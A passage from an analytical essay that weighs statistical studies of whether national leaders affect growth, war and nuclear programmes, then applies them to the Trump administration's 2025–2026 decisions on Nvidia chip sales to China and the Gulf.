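Voters may wait decades for the benefits of publicly funded research, which gives elected leaders less reason to fund it than policies with immediate effects. Lamberova's *The Puzzling Politics of R&D* suggests that leaders can benefit sooner by using research to look competent. In her mathematical model, only a competent leader can choose good research projects, so voters treat support for research as a sign of skill. If holding office is valuable enough, incompetent leaders also fund research to look competent, and the country spends too much on it.

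Lamberova first compared rich countries' research budgets with Gallup surveys of confidence in their national governments. Extra research spending worth 0.1% of GDP was associated with about 2.4 percentage points more confidence, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about five points. When she measured research as a share of the government's budget, the link was not statistically significant.

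She then asked online volunteers to compare invented politicians, some of whom favoured research and others education, infrastructure or bringing existing technology to market. The 2,246 attentive American participants rated the research supporters as more competent but were no more willing to re-elect them. The 1,013 attentive Russians rated them as more competent and were also more willing to re-elect them. Neither sample represented its country, and real voters rarely choose between politicians on research policy alone. An American president therefore has at most a weak electoral reason to fund AI research, and the reward may come more from announcing a programme than from its results.

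### Business interests and chips for the Gulf

Money can be an incentive too. In May 2025, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced plans for a very large data centre campus in the United Arab Emirates. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Biden's administration had been much more cautious, partly because it feared the technology might reach China. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

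Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both G42 and the investment firm MGX. In September 2025, The New York Times examined MGX's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company that the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff helped found. The arrangement became public about two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper said it had no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

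The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. *How to Make Sense of Trump's TikTok Deal* (Chander, 2026) describes how MGX also joined Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake in buying control of TikTok's American business.

The White House denied any conflict of interest and said Trump's children managed his assets in a trust. Trump said he had not known about the purchase of the World Liberty stake and that his sons were handling the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the sale, and that the sale had nothing to do with chip policy.

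The payments gave Trump's family a financial interest in good relations with the Emirates, but they don't show that this interest changed the decision. A president without it could also have approved the sales. The Emirates have money and energy for data centres, and supporters of the deal argued that refusing would push the Gulf states towards Huawei. Messages or testimony linking the two deals would be much stronger evidence of influence, as would records showing that Trump or Witkoff overruled officials' advice or gave the Emirates better terms than similar buyers that had no business with their families. Saudi Arabia, which got the same number of chips in November, is a poor comparison because the Trump Organization licenses its name to property projects there.

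### When the incentive or the person stays the same

An election close to a decision shows that a leader had a motive, but not that the motive was decisive. Angela Merkel, for example, faced a difficult state election when she turned against nuclear power in March 2011. Cases in which only the leader or only the incentive changes are more useful.

John Gorton and William McMahon led the same Australian party and answered to much the same voters, but only Gorton wanted nuclear weapons. Incentives can't easily explain that difference. They can more easily explain why many different local officials in China built data centres, since their posts rewarded building them.

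Biden and Trump both wanted young voters in 2024. Biden's campaign joined TikTok that February, but two months later he signed the law that could ban it. This is some evidence that the individual leader mattered, though the two men's incentives were not identical. As president, Biden would have taken the blame for a security failure, and the law's deadline fell after the election. Congress had also attached the bill to military aid that he badly wanted.

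As a senator in December 2022, Marco Rubio introduced a bill to ban TikTok. In 2025 he became secretary of state in the administration that kept it running. His beliefs may not have changed, but opposing TikTok now meant opposing the president who had appointed him. An analyst would have learned little from Rubio's Senate record about what he would do in his new job.

Trump's incentives changed again after the November 2026 midterms, because there are no more congressional elections before the vote to choose his successor. If he held a position on AI mainly to help Republicans in 2026, he now has less reason to keep it, whereas a position that reflects his own convictions should last. But his family still has business interests and he still wants to influence the succession, so either could be part of the reason he keeps a position.

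## What happens to countries when the leader changes

When William McMahon replaced John Gorton in 1971, the Australian government lost interest in nuclear weapons, though the country's circumstances stayed much the same. One pair of leaders can't show how often a change of leader matters, so economists and political scientists have compared hundreds of them. Most have studied economic growth, because growth figures exist for nearly every country. Growth is a demanding test because, as *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) points out, a leader might influence many policies without affecting anything as large as a national economy.

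Comparing growth before and after each change of leader can mislead because of the problem Jervis raised: the economy affects when leaders leave. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. If voters throw out a government during an ordinary recession and the economy then recovers as it would have anyway, the new leader will seem to have caused the recovery. Collecting more elections doesn't help, because the same error appears in all of them.

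### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken looked for changes of leader whose timing had nothing to do with the economy. They gathered data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office. They left out 28 assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. The other 77 leaders, including Gorton's predecessor, Harold Holt, died of natural causes, most often heart disease, or in accidents. Jones and Olken had enough growth data to use 57 of these deaths.

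For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth always fluctuates, so the question was whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. Their measure was

J = variance of the changes in growth around leaders' deaths ÷ variance expected from ordinary fluctuations.

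If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.31, and a result at least that high would occur about 6% of the time if leaders had no effect. In a second test, which ranked each change against other changes in the same country, the corresponding probability was about 2%. Excluding ten leaders who had governed for less than two years, and so had little time to affect anything, made the evidence stronger.

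J can also be turned into a rough size for the effect. If *N* is the normal yearly fluctuation in growth and *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, then

effect of a better leader ≈ √[(J − 1) × *N*² ÷ *T*].

With *N* at 6 percentage points and *T* at 5, the formula gives √(0.31 × 36 ÷ 5), or about 1.5 points of growth a year. A "better" leader here is one standard deviation above average, or better for growth than about five leaders in six. An extra 1.5 points a year would make an economy about 16% larger after a decade. The formula assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. If they tend to be alike, the true effect is larger, because the deaths then replaced leaders with similar ones.

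Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and fought a guerrilla insurgency. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. Any single case like this could be a coincidence, so the study uses all 57 deaths.

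Jones and Olken checked their main assumption in two ways. They tried to predict the deaths from earlier growth and couldn't. They also pretended that each death had happened five or six years before it did, and found nothing unusual at the false dates.

The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats who died in office, the estimated effect of a better leader was 2.1 points a year, while the deaths of 22 leaders of democracies had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken found strong effects for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties but none for 15 whose countries had them. They found a similar contrast between autocracies without a legislature and those with one. These groups are very small, but the pattern suggests that an autocrat matters most where no other institution can resist. Knowing that China is an autocracy is therefore not enough to predict how much its leader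 matters, because it also has one of the world's strongest parties.

A result of "no effect" doesn't show whether the office was weak or filtration had produced a successor much like the dead leader.

Jones and Olken then applied the ranking test to particular policies. Inflation and the broad money supply changed unusually after the deaths of autocrats. They found no persuasive evidence that government spending, trade or armed conflict changed, but this is weak evidence against leader effects, since tariff figures existed for only 16 of the 57 deaths and wars are too rare for a sample of this size. Still, it is unclear how leaders seem to have changed growth when most of the policies through which they might have done so show no clear change. Land seizures like Machel's could be part of the explanation, because none of these statistics would record them directly.

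### Shuffling the leaders' terms

Deaths in office are rare, and a sudden death may disrupt an economy whoever takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that uses every change of leader and needs only the dates of their terms and a yearly outcome such as growth. It has four steps:

1. Measure how strongly the outcomes cluster by leader. The measure is r², the share of the total variation that lies between leaders and not within their terms.
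2. Shuffle the order of the leaders in each country. Every leader keeps a single unbroken term of the original length, and the outcomes stay in the years when they happened.
3. Measure the clustering again with the false terms.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often the false terms produce more clustering than the real ones. That share is the p-value. A low one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

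Without the shuffling, r² is almost meaningless. Good years tend to follow good years, so any division of history into blocks will seem to explain some of the variation. American mayors' actual terms appear to explain 60.8% of the variation in local employment, but when Berry and Fowler assigned the mayors false terms, those appeared to explain 60.6% on average.

An invented country shows how the calculation works. Ana governs for three years, then Ben for two, then Cara for one. Growth in the six years is 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 6% and 0%, an average of 3%. The squared distances from that average add up to 32. Ana's own average is 2%, Ben's is 6% and Cara's is 0%, and the squared distances from these add up to only 2. So r² is 1 − 2 ÷ 32, or 94%. There are six possible orders:

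| Order of leaders | How it divides the years | Variation left within terms | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara (real) | 1, 2, 3 / 6, 6 / 0 | 2 | 94% |
| Ben, Ana, Cara | 1, 2 / 3, 6, 6 / 0 | 6.5 | 80% |
| Ana, Cara, Ben | 1, 2, 3 / 6 / 6, 0 | 20 | 38% |
| Ben, Cara, Ana | 1, 2 / 3 / 6, 6, 0 | 24.5 | 23% |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | 1 / 2, 3 / 6, 6, 0 | 24.5 | 23% |
| Cara, Ana, Ben | 1 / 2, 3, 6 / 6, 0 | 26.7 | 17% |

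The real order fits best, but with six possible orders it would come first by luck one time in six (17%), well above the 5% that researchers usually accept. If the real order also came first in a second country with three leaders, the chance would fall to one in 36, or about 3%. The test therefore needs many leaders, and preferably many countries. It also needs terms of different lengths, because if Ana, Ben and Cara had each governed for two years, every order would divide the years in the same way and fit equally well.

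The table gives some of Berry and Fowler's results. The growth data run from 1876 to 2010, and the American data cover various periods since 1951.

| Leaders and outcome | r² with real terms | Average r² after shuffling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders: growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.003 |
| Countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 0.053 |
| Countries that changed system | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.006 |
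| Countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 0.506 |
| US governors: state revenue | 43.2% | 15.2% | below 0.001 |
| US governors: federal aid | 13.5% | 12.0% | 0.040 |
| US governors: property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 0.038 |
| US governors: employment | 45.0% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| US mayors: employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.429 |

For national leaders, the gap between the real and shuffled figures looks small, but only three of 1,000 shuffles produced a larger figure than the real terms. Berry and Fowler used simulations to estimate the size of the effect. They estimated that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth a year. Jones and Olken had reached almost the same number by a very different method, which makes both results more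 believable. Neither study detected an effect on growth from leaders of democracies.

The results for American governors bear more directly on who determines a policy. Governors affected how much money their states raised and how much federal money those states received, but not incomes or employment. When Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, the governors' effects hardly changed. This suggests that governors of the same party and state can differ in ways that affect state revenue. It doesn't show which personal differences were responsible, or whether they were lasting traits. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes tested, even in cities that give them more authority.

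The test has a weakness that the study of deaths avoids. If voters keep leaders who preside over good times and remove those who preside over bad ones, outcomes will cluster by leader even if leaders have no effect on them. Berry and Fowler found that about 19% of national leaders leave office in a given year, and that unusually strong growth (one standard deviation higher) lowers that figure for the following year by only 2.4 percentage points. In their simulations, an effect this small barely changed the test's results.

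They also assumed that leaders affect growth only while they are in office. If a leader founds a university or subsidises a factory, a successor may get the credit for the results. That would matter a great deal for chip policy, because factories like TSMC's in Arizona take years to start production.

### Why we can't tell which leaders made the difference

Both are tests of whether leaders differ from one another, but voters and forecasters usually want to know about one particular leader. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of the 646 who governed for at least three years and had complete growth data, only 44 had an effect distinguishable from zero, 26 positive and 18 negative. For the other 93%, the data could not show whether the leader had helped or harmed growth.

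This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because researchers can know that leaders differ without knowing which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings estimated that the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth was 1.3 percentage points a year, close to the 1.5 that Jones and Olken found.

To see why, suppose that someone tosses each of 1,000 coins ten times, and that half the coins land heads 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The variance in the number of heads will be 36% higher than it would be with fair coins, so a statistician could be confident that many of the coins were biased. But a coin that landed heads six times would still have a 31% chance of favouring tails. The 57 deaths that Jones and Olken studied are like the whole collection of coins, while a single president's term is like ten tosses of one coin.

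Easterly and Pennings dealt with luck by giving leaders only part of the credit for their records. Leaving out their adjustments for region and country, the share of credit is

share = *L*² ÷ (*L*² + *N*² ÷ *years in office*),

where *L* is the standard deviation of leaders' true effects and *N* is the standard deviation of yearly luck. Take *L* as 1.5 points and *N* as 5, which are close to the real values. A leader who governs for four years gets a share of 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 25 ÷ 4), or 26%. If growth was 4 points above normal throughout those years, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is only about 1 point, with a 95% range from −1.5 to 3.6. Even a spectacular term is therefore compatible with a leader who did some harm.

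Judging leaders by their raw growth records is less accurate than ignoring those records. In Easterly and Pennings's simulations, crediting leaders with the average growth of their terms produced a typical error of 3.2 points, while assuming that all leaders were the same produced an error of 1.5 points. Their own method took much more work and reduced the error only slightly further, to 1.3 points.

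Easterly and Pennings's list of significant leaders includes some famous names and many surprises. Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980, comes first. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's economic rise, ranks 186th and is not on the list, because Chinese growth fluctuated widely and was also high under most of China's other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their approach gives too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed his country permanently and so raised growth under his successors as well as during his own rule. The list also changes when they use other growth data, so a leader's inclusion should be treated as tentative.

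Leaders of autocracies were not more likely to appear on the list. Established democracies supplied 16 of the 44 significant leaders (36%) but only 27% of the leaders in the sample. Easterly and Pennings's 2020 paper estimates slightly more variation between leaders in autocracies (a standard deviation of 1.35 points) than in democracies (1.04), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Berry and Fowler, however, describe Easterly and Pennings as finding at least as much variation in democracies as in autocracies.

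The democracies' share is larger mainly because their economies are steadier. Luck moves growth by about 2.6 points a year in established democracies and by 5 points elsewhere, so an autocrat can have a larger effect and still be harder to identify. By the simplified formula, a leader whose true effect is one standard deviation above average, and whose record reflects it perfectly, would need about 30 years in office in a democracy before the 95% range excluded zero, and about 64 years in an autocracy.

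### Leaders' backgrounds and war

Economic growth depends on millions of people, so it is a poor guide to what leaders choose. Other researchers have studied decisions that leaders make more directly, such as whether to threaten or use force. Unlike the growth researchers, they also try to identify which personal characteristics matter.

For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected biographical facts about national leaders from 1875 to 2004, including their military service, education, careers and families, and compared them with records of which leaders started armed disputes with other countries. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start disputes, as were former rebels. One plausible reason is that soldiers who have never fought are comfortable with military force but have not experienced the harm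 it does. The book also combines the biographical facts into an index of how much risk each leader was likely to take.

Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, object that researchers often fail to derive measures of this kind independently of the conflicts in which the leaders took part. The risk index is open to this criticism because it weights background facts by how well they predicted disputes. If former rebels started many disputes, the index gives rebels a high score, so using that score to explain the same disputes is circular.

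Carter and Smith tried to avoid the problem by treating hawkishness as a hidden quality and inferring it from leaders' biographies, as an examiner infers a pupil's ability from test answers. Their version of the same biographical data covers 2,965 leaders, of whom about 31% had served in the military, 22% had seen combat and 26% had been rebels. Their simplest model uses 11 facts about military service, rebellion and how the leader came to power, but not whether the leader started a dispute. To fix the direction of the scale, they added Adolf Hitler at one end and the Dalai Lama at the other.

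Two of Carter and Smith's four models are still partly circular. They use 36 facts about leaders, including whether a leader was a lawyer, an orphan or divorced. It is unclear which of these should make someone more hawkish, so Carter and Smith checked how each fact correlated with starting disputes and reversed the coding of 14 that correlated negatively. The measure of hawkishness therefore includes information about the disputes leaders started. The other two models, which use 11 facts, provide cleaner evidence.

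Circularity matters less for prediction than for explanation. A risk index could be useful if it predicted the behaviour of leaders outside the data used to build it, just as an insurer can set premiums from past accidents without knowing why some drivers crash, provided the premiums also fit new drivers. Successful predictions would still be weak evidence that a leader's background caused the behaviour, because countries with dangerous neighbours may both choose more soldiers as leaders and get into more disputes.

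### Former rebels and nuclear weapons

The closest parallel to AI in these studies is the decision to build a nuclear weapon, which also involves an expensive new technology that may change the balance of power. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, and found that former rebels were about 6.4 times as likely as other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, with other measured factors held equal.

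They give two reasons to expect this. People who have fought a government know how easily one can fall, so as leaders they value independence highly and dislike relying on allies. Mao Zedong feared that countries without the bomb would have to obey those that had it. Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French during the Second World War, doubted that France could depend on American protection. Former rebels also tend to be unusually tolerant of risk, or to underestimate it because an earlier gamble succeeded. This matters because a country that seeks a bomb may face sanctions or an attack on its reactors.

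The definition of a rebel covers anyone who took part in an attempt to overthrow a government, so it includes Park Chung Hee, the general who seized power in South Korea in 1961, as well as guerrillas like Mao. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that the results don't depend on de Gaulle, whose classification as a rebel is debatable, and remain much the same when all French leaders are excluded.

A harder problem is that the same conditions might produce both rebel leaders and nuclear programmes. A country with a violent history and hostile neighbours could have more former rebels in office and more reason to want a bomb, even if the leader's past made no difference. Fuhrmann and Horowitz still found a link between rebel experience and nuclear programmes after controlling for civil war, the type of government and whether the leader had come to power irregularly. The link also remained when they compared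 leaders of the same country with one another, which rules out explanations based on features of a country that never change.

These checks make the finding much harder to dismiss, but they can't rule out the possibility that a country faced a growing danger at about the same time as a former rebel took power. Researchers can't assign rebel pasts at random, and the timing of a rebel's rise to power is seldom random, unlike that of the deaths in Jones and Olken's study. Reverse causation is therefore less of a concern for the evidence that leaders affect growth than for the evidence that former rebels seek nuclear weapons, although the decision to seek nuclear weapons is more relevant to AI policy.

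A large relative difference can also leave most individual predictions wrong. Suppose 1% of other leaders pursued nuclear weapons. About 6% of former rebels would then have done so, and an analyst who expected every former rebel to seek a bomb would be wrong about 94% of the time. The pattern also fails to account for some leaders who wanted a bomb, such as Gorton, who had been a fighter pilot and not a rebel. Jacques Hymans's theory of fear and pride fits him better, though Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that the two accounts may be compatible, because fighting as a rebel could produce that outlook.

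### Applying the results to AI

There seems to be no comparable statistical test of leaders' influence on AI policy, and the record is still too short for one. The United States has had two presidents since ChatGPT appeared. Joe Biden and Donald Trump have two calendar years each from 2023 to 2026, so swapping them changes nothing, and Berry and Fowler's test could not detect a difference between them, however large. Counting in months makes the terms slightly unequal, but with only two possible orders, the real one would still rank first half the time by chance. China has had a single leader throughout, so the test has no order of leaders to shuffle. Neither country has had a leader die in office during this period.

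A useful test would have to pool many countries and use a yearly measure of policy that means the same thing in each. National AI strategies would be a poor measure because governments with very different leaders publish similar ones. Public spending on compute would be better, but governments may count it differently and often announce money years before they spend it.

Until such a test exists, the studies of growth and war can help set expectations, if read with care about what they measured. Jones and Olken found that leaders of democracies don't detectably affect growth, which they explain by the institutions that restrain elected leaders. Those institutions restrain an American president strongly on statutes and budgets, but much less on chip export licences, so the growth result doesn't show that presidents have no effect on AI policy. If constraints are what matter, a president deciding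 on a licence may have more in common with the less constrained autocrats in the study than with a typical democratic leader trying to improve the economy. This is an inference from their explanation, and no one has tested it on export controls.

Leaders have more control over policy than over its outcomes. The results for governors, who affected their states' finances but not employment, fit this pattern, as does Trump's experience with North Korea. Rapid progress by American AI companies during a president's term is therefore weak evidence that the president's policies were good.

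The nuclear findings are harder to apply to AI. Governments ran the nuclear programmes and kept them secret, and as far as Fuhrmann and Horowitz know, no country has made a sustained attempt to build a bomb without its leader's support. Private companies develop most advanced AI models, and they would continue under a president who had no interest in AI. The reasoning about rebels might still apply to a narrower choice, such as whether to rely on an ally's chips or pay more for domestic ones. But Biden, Trump and Xi Jinping have never been rebels, so this trait can't explain any difference between their AI policies.

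AI policy is in one respect easier to study than economic growth. Economists have to separate a leader's contribution to growth from years of good and bad luck, whereas a decision to approve or refuse a chip sale has a date, a document and often witnesses. Researchers still have to work out what another leader would have decided in the same situation, and detailed records of a few decisions may help more with that than a large data set.

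## Who decided on AI chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Donald Trump's administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, asked for a share of the revenue, approved a far more powerful chip, and then tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The rivalry between the United States and China didn't change direction that often, so it alone can't explain each decision.

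A fair test of Trump's influence is to compare him with other Republicans who might have won in 2024. His main rivals for the nomination, Nikki Haley and Ron DeSantis, both wanted to end China's normal trading status with the United States. Candidates often soften their positions in office, as Eisenhower did, so the reactions of Republicans in Congress to each decision are also useful evidence. Many of these members were reluctant to criticise a president from their own party, however, and may have understated their objections.

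| Date | Decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser, through third countries |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the government has promised it H20 licences | Looser |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China | Unchanged |
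| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25% payment | Looser |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS publishes the conditions for H200 sales | Looser, within limits |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases a rule on rented chips and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds the cloud company Megaspeed to the Entity List | Tighter |

### The H20 restriction of April 2025

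Officials had discussed restricting Nvidia's H20 chip since Biden's presidency, and by early April 2025 the new administration had been preparing to do so for months, according to two unnamed sources quoted by Connecticut Public (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where guests paid $1 million each. The same sources said that the White House had put the plan on hold. Data Center Dynamics linked the change to Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres, but said it was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump directly. The pause surprised many people in the chip industry, who had expected tighter controls (Fortune, 2025).

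Any reprieve was very short. Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that the US government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that could move data as quickly. Officials said they worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, one group thought the Chinese company Tencent had probably already used H20s in breach of existing limits on supercomputers.

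On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The same day, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States. It lost the sales despite its pledge and its chief executive's attendance at the dinner. Nvidia (2025) later reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed.

The two sources may have been wrong about the pause, or the White House may have changed its mind twice in about a week. Either way, the restriction fits the structural and bureaucratic explanations better than a personal one, because officials had drafted it before the dinner and went ahead with it afterwards. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China had also asked for tighter limits on the chip. Haley or DeSantis would probably have made the same decision. The timing depended more on Trump,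 who raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% on the day the government informed Nvidia of the restriction.

### Dropping the Diffusion Rule without replacing it

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025. Nvidia had criticized the rule since January, several Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick to withdraw it in April, and David Sacks opposed it from inside the White House.

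The Commerce Department abandoned the rule two days before the deadline, on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia to announce technology deals. The rule would have capped AI chip sales to both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. So many Republicans, companies and foreign governments opposed it that almost any Republican president would have dropped or greatly weakened it.

The administration then took 18 months to replace it, which is harder to explain. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that period which parts still applied. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the delay had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips go to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

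The replacement was probably delayed in part because BIS was losing the experts who could write it. The delay also suited Nvidia and a president who prefers to negotiate large sales one at a time. A different Republican president might well have dropped the rule but replaced it within a year.

The repeal of Biden's rule in November 2026 was partial. BIS removed several licence exemptions and the controls on AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but kept the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Trump's officials kept this part of the rule, which helped them restrict China.

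### Why the H20 returned in July

Huang had campaigned against the controls in public. At a trade show in Taiwan in May 2025, he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that Chinese developers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would build their software around Huawei's chips, which would make Huawei stronger worldwide. Sacks made a similar case within the administration. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that it expected to sell the H20 to China again.

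Trump's officials explained the decision in two ways. Lutnick said the United States was selling only its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. He also said the sales were part of an agreement with China over magnets made from rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip, though in June he had told senators that the administration was not trading chips for rare earths.

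Perhaps both explanations are true, and Huang's argument made it easier to give up something that Chinese negotiators wanted. Other decisions, such as that month's exchange of chip-design software for rare earths, support the bargaining explanation well. In October the administration suspended for a year a new rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, while China suspended its own new controls on rare earths.

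Any American president would feel the pressure if car factories ran short of magnets, and China's control of the rare earth supply let it cause such a shortage. But Trump's trade policy gave Beijing a reason to do so. China tightened its controls on rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. A president with a milder tariff policy might never have needed to offer the H20 in return for rare earths.

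Some influential Republicans objected to the July decision. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick within days to criticise it. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and 19 other specialists signed a letter calling it a mistake. Haley or DeSantis would have been more likely to listen to people like them than to Huang. The July decision is therefore better evidence of a leader effect than the April one, though another president facing the same shortage of rare earths might have made the same trade.

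### The 15% payment

Huang visited the White House again on 6 August 2025, and BIS began issuing H20 licences two days later. Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

The money was too small to be a serious motive for the government as a whole. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April. At that rate,

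yearly payment = 15% × $4.6 billion × 4 ≈ $2.8 billion,

which is about 0.05% of federal revenue. The payment was also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 forbids the Commerce Department to charge for licence applications. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had not published a rule requiring it.

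Of all the decisions in this period, the payment is the most likely to have come from the president's personal style. Few officials or rival politicians had been asking for such an arrangement, and it resembles Trump's deal-making over TikTok. Haley or DeSantis seem unlikely to have negotiated a percentage with a chief executive.

Even so, Trump's style may not have caused the sales. Suppose another Republican had a 40% chance of allowing the H20 again and, having allowed it, a 5% chance of asking for a share of the revenue. The chance of both would be 2%. Trump's deal would then look almost entirely personal, although the sales themselves had a good chance of happening anyway. An analyst who describes a decision in more detail will nearly always find a larger leader effect.

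### From Blackwell to the H200

Huang also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time. Trump said in October 2025 that he might discuss it with Xi Jinping when they met in Busan, South Korea. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that Marco Rubio, the trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick had advised against the sale. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell.

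If the report is right, advisers changed the outcome of one of the year's most important chip decisions. Trump could have overruled them, as Kennedy sometimes overruled his advisers, but they were nearly united and he gave way. Lutnick's reported position also matters for later events because it shows that he did not support every sale Nvidia wanted.

The advisers only partly succeeded. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had told Xi that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. He excluded Blackwell and later chips. The H200 is older than Blackwell, but it has about 6.7 times the processing power of the H20. Huang had met Trump five days before the announcement. Sacks defended the decision, arguing that American companies should compete with Huawei in China.

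On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. Prosecutors described these chips as important for military uses. The department was therefore treating the H200 as a danger to national security while the president was allowing its sale to China.

To put the offer into practice, BIS published rules in January 2026 that required independent testing in the United States and checks on buyers. The rules also limited Nvidia's sales to China to half the number of these chips it sold to American customers. The testing helped with the legal problem, because chips made in Taiwan would now pass through the United States on their way to China and the government could collect the 25% as an import tariff. Trump had decided to allow the sales and set the 25% charge, while the agencies worked out the legal form and many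 of the limits.

Haley or DeSantis could also have approved H200 sales to China as president, but approval seems considerably less likely under either of them. Both had taken a harder line than Trump, and neither had his habit of treating relations with China as relations with Xi. Most Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted in January for a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Still, supporters could make an argument that did not depend on who was president, because Huawei's chips were improving and a strict ban would leave it the whole Chinese market.

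### Beijing's response

China's government resisted the sales. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, the country's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security weaknesses. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders control them. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter that ended in late October. The US government's 15% share of revenue from sales to China would have been at most about $7.5 million.

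Something similar happened with the H200. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Chinese customs officials held back shipments in January, but later that month the government approved some purchases by large technology companies. In late February, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

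Chinese officials seem to have disagreed. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said that China's leaders wanted to keep up with American AI companies, but that the more influential officials preferred to build up domestic chipmakers and eventually do without Nvidia (quoted in Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*).

These refusals weaken Huang's argument that sales would keep China dependent, since Beijing could also see dependence as a danger and limit its purchases. They also show that a president's decision may have little effect by itself. Trump's approval was necessary for legal sales of the H20 and H200, but for months it barely changed how many chips Chinese companies received.

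### The 2026 dispute over Megaspeed

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, supplied them with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Such renting was generally legal, but American officials also suspected Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

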